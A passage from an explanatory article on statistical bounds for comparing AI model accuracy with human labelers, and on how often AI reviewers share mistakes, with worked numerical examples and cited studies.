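where the sum covers every pair of people i and j, including each person paired with themselves. Suppose there are ten people, and any two of them agree on 64% of items. The limit is then √[(10 + 90 × 0.64) / 100], or about 82%. The formula doesn't require independence. It assumes only that when one person is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Shared mistakes make people agree more often, which raises the limit and makes it less informative, but it remains valid.

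The second result is that a model is at least as accurate as its rate of agreement with the people's combined label, such as a majority vote. If the model agrees with that label on 88% of items, it is right at least 88% of the time, and so is more accurate than the average person. Xu and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that some models that judge sentiment, or whether one sentence follows from another, were probably already superhuman.

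This second limit needs the riskier assumption that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. With only two labels, the model has to be right on more than half of the items that the majority gets wrong. A model trained on human labels may not meet this condition, because it may have learned the humans' mistakes too.

Suppose the majority is right on 85 of 100 items. The model agrees with the majority on 76 of those 85 and repeats 12 of the majority's 15 mistakes. It therefore agrees with the majority on 88 items but is right on only 79, the 76 plus the 3 where it didn't repeat the majority's mistake. The supposed minimum accuracy of 88% is nine points too high, and the model may be no better than the people.

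Xu and colleagues also give a formula for how confident we can be in such a comparison. With limits of 82% and 88%, the simpler version gives a confidence of about 77% for 1,000 items and over 99.99% for 10,000. These figures allow for an unlucky sample, but not for a model that shares the majority's mistakes, and a larger sample won't fix that.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Developers often use one AI model to check another, so it matters how often models make the same mistakes. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 errors. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss about 10. But if the second reviewer misses 60 of the 100 errors that the first one misses, the two will find 860 of the same errors and 940 different errors in total. The overlap formula gives an estimated total of 900 × 900 / 860, or about 942 errors. The developer would think that the reviewers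 had missed about two errors, when they had missed 60.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of benchmark questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) adds indirect evidence from mathematics. It used a small language model to estimate how predictable each step in a solution was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistaken steps averaged 0.33 when written by AI models and 0.11 when written by human students. Small models from two other developers showed the same pattern. A model may be more likely to repeat or miss another model's mistake if it finds the mistaken step predictable. But the measurements don't show how often that happens, since a model could find a step predictable and still mark it as wrong.

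Models differ in some of their faults. In Potash's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than those calculated from its other estimates, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. Comparing two such models could expose problems that questioning either one repeatedly would not. Asking the same model again helps with errors that vary from one answer to the next. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster, the Brier score improved by 6.6%. But averaging can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

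Developers can measure how often two models share mistakes by giving both the same questions with known answers. For questions whose answers nobody can judge, developers have to assume that the models share mistakes about as often. The real rate may be higher if a question is hard because the published evidence is misleading, since both models probably learned from that evidence.
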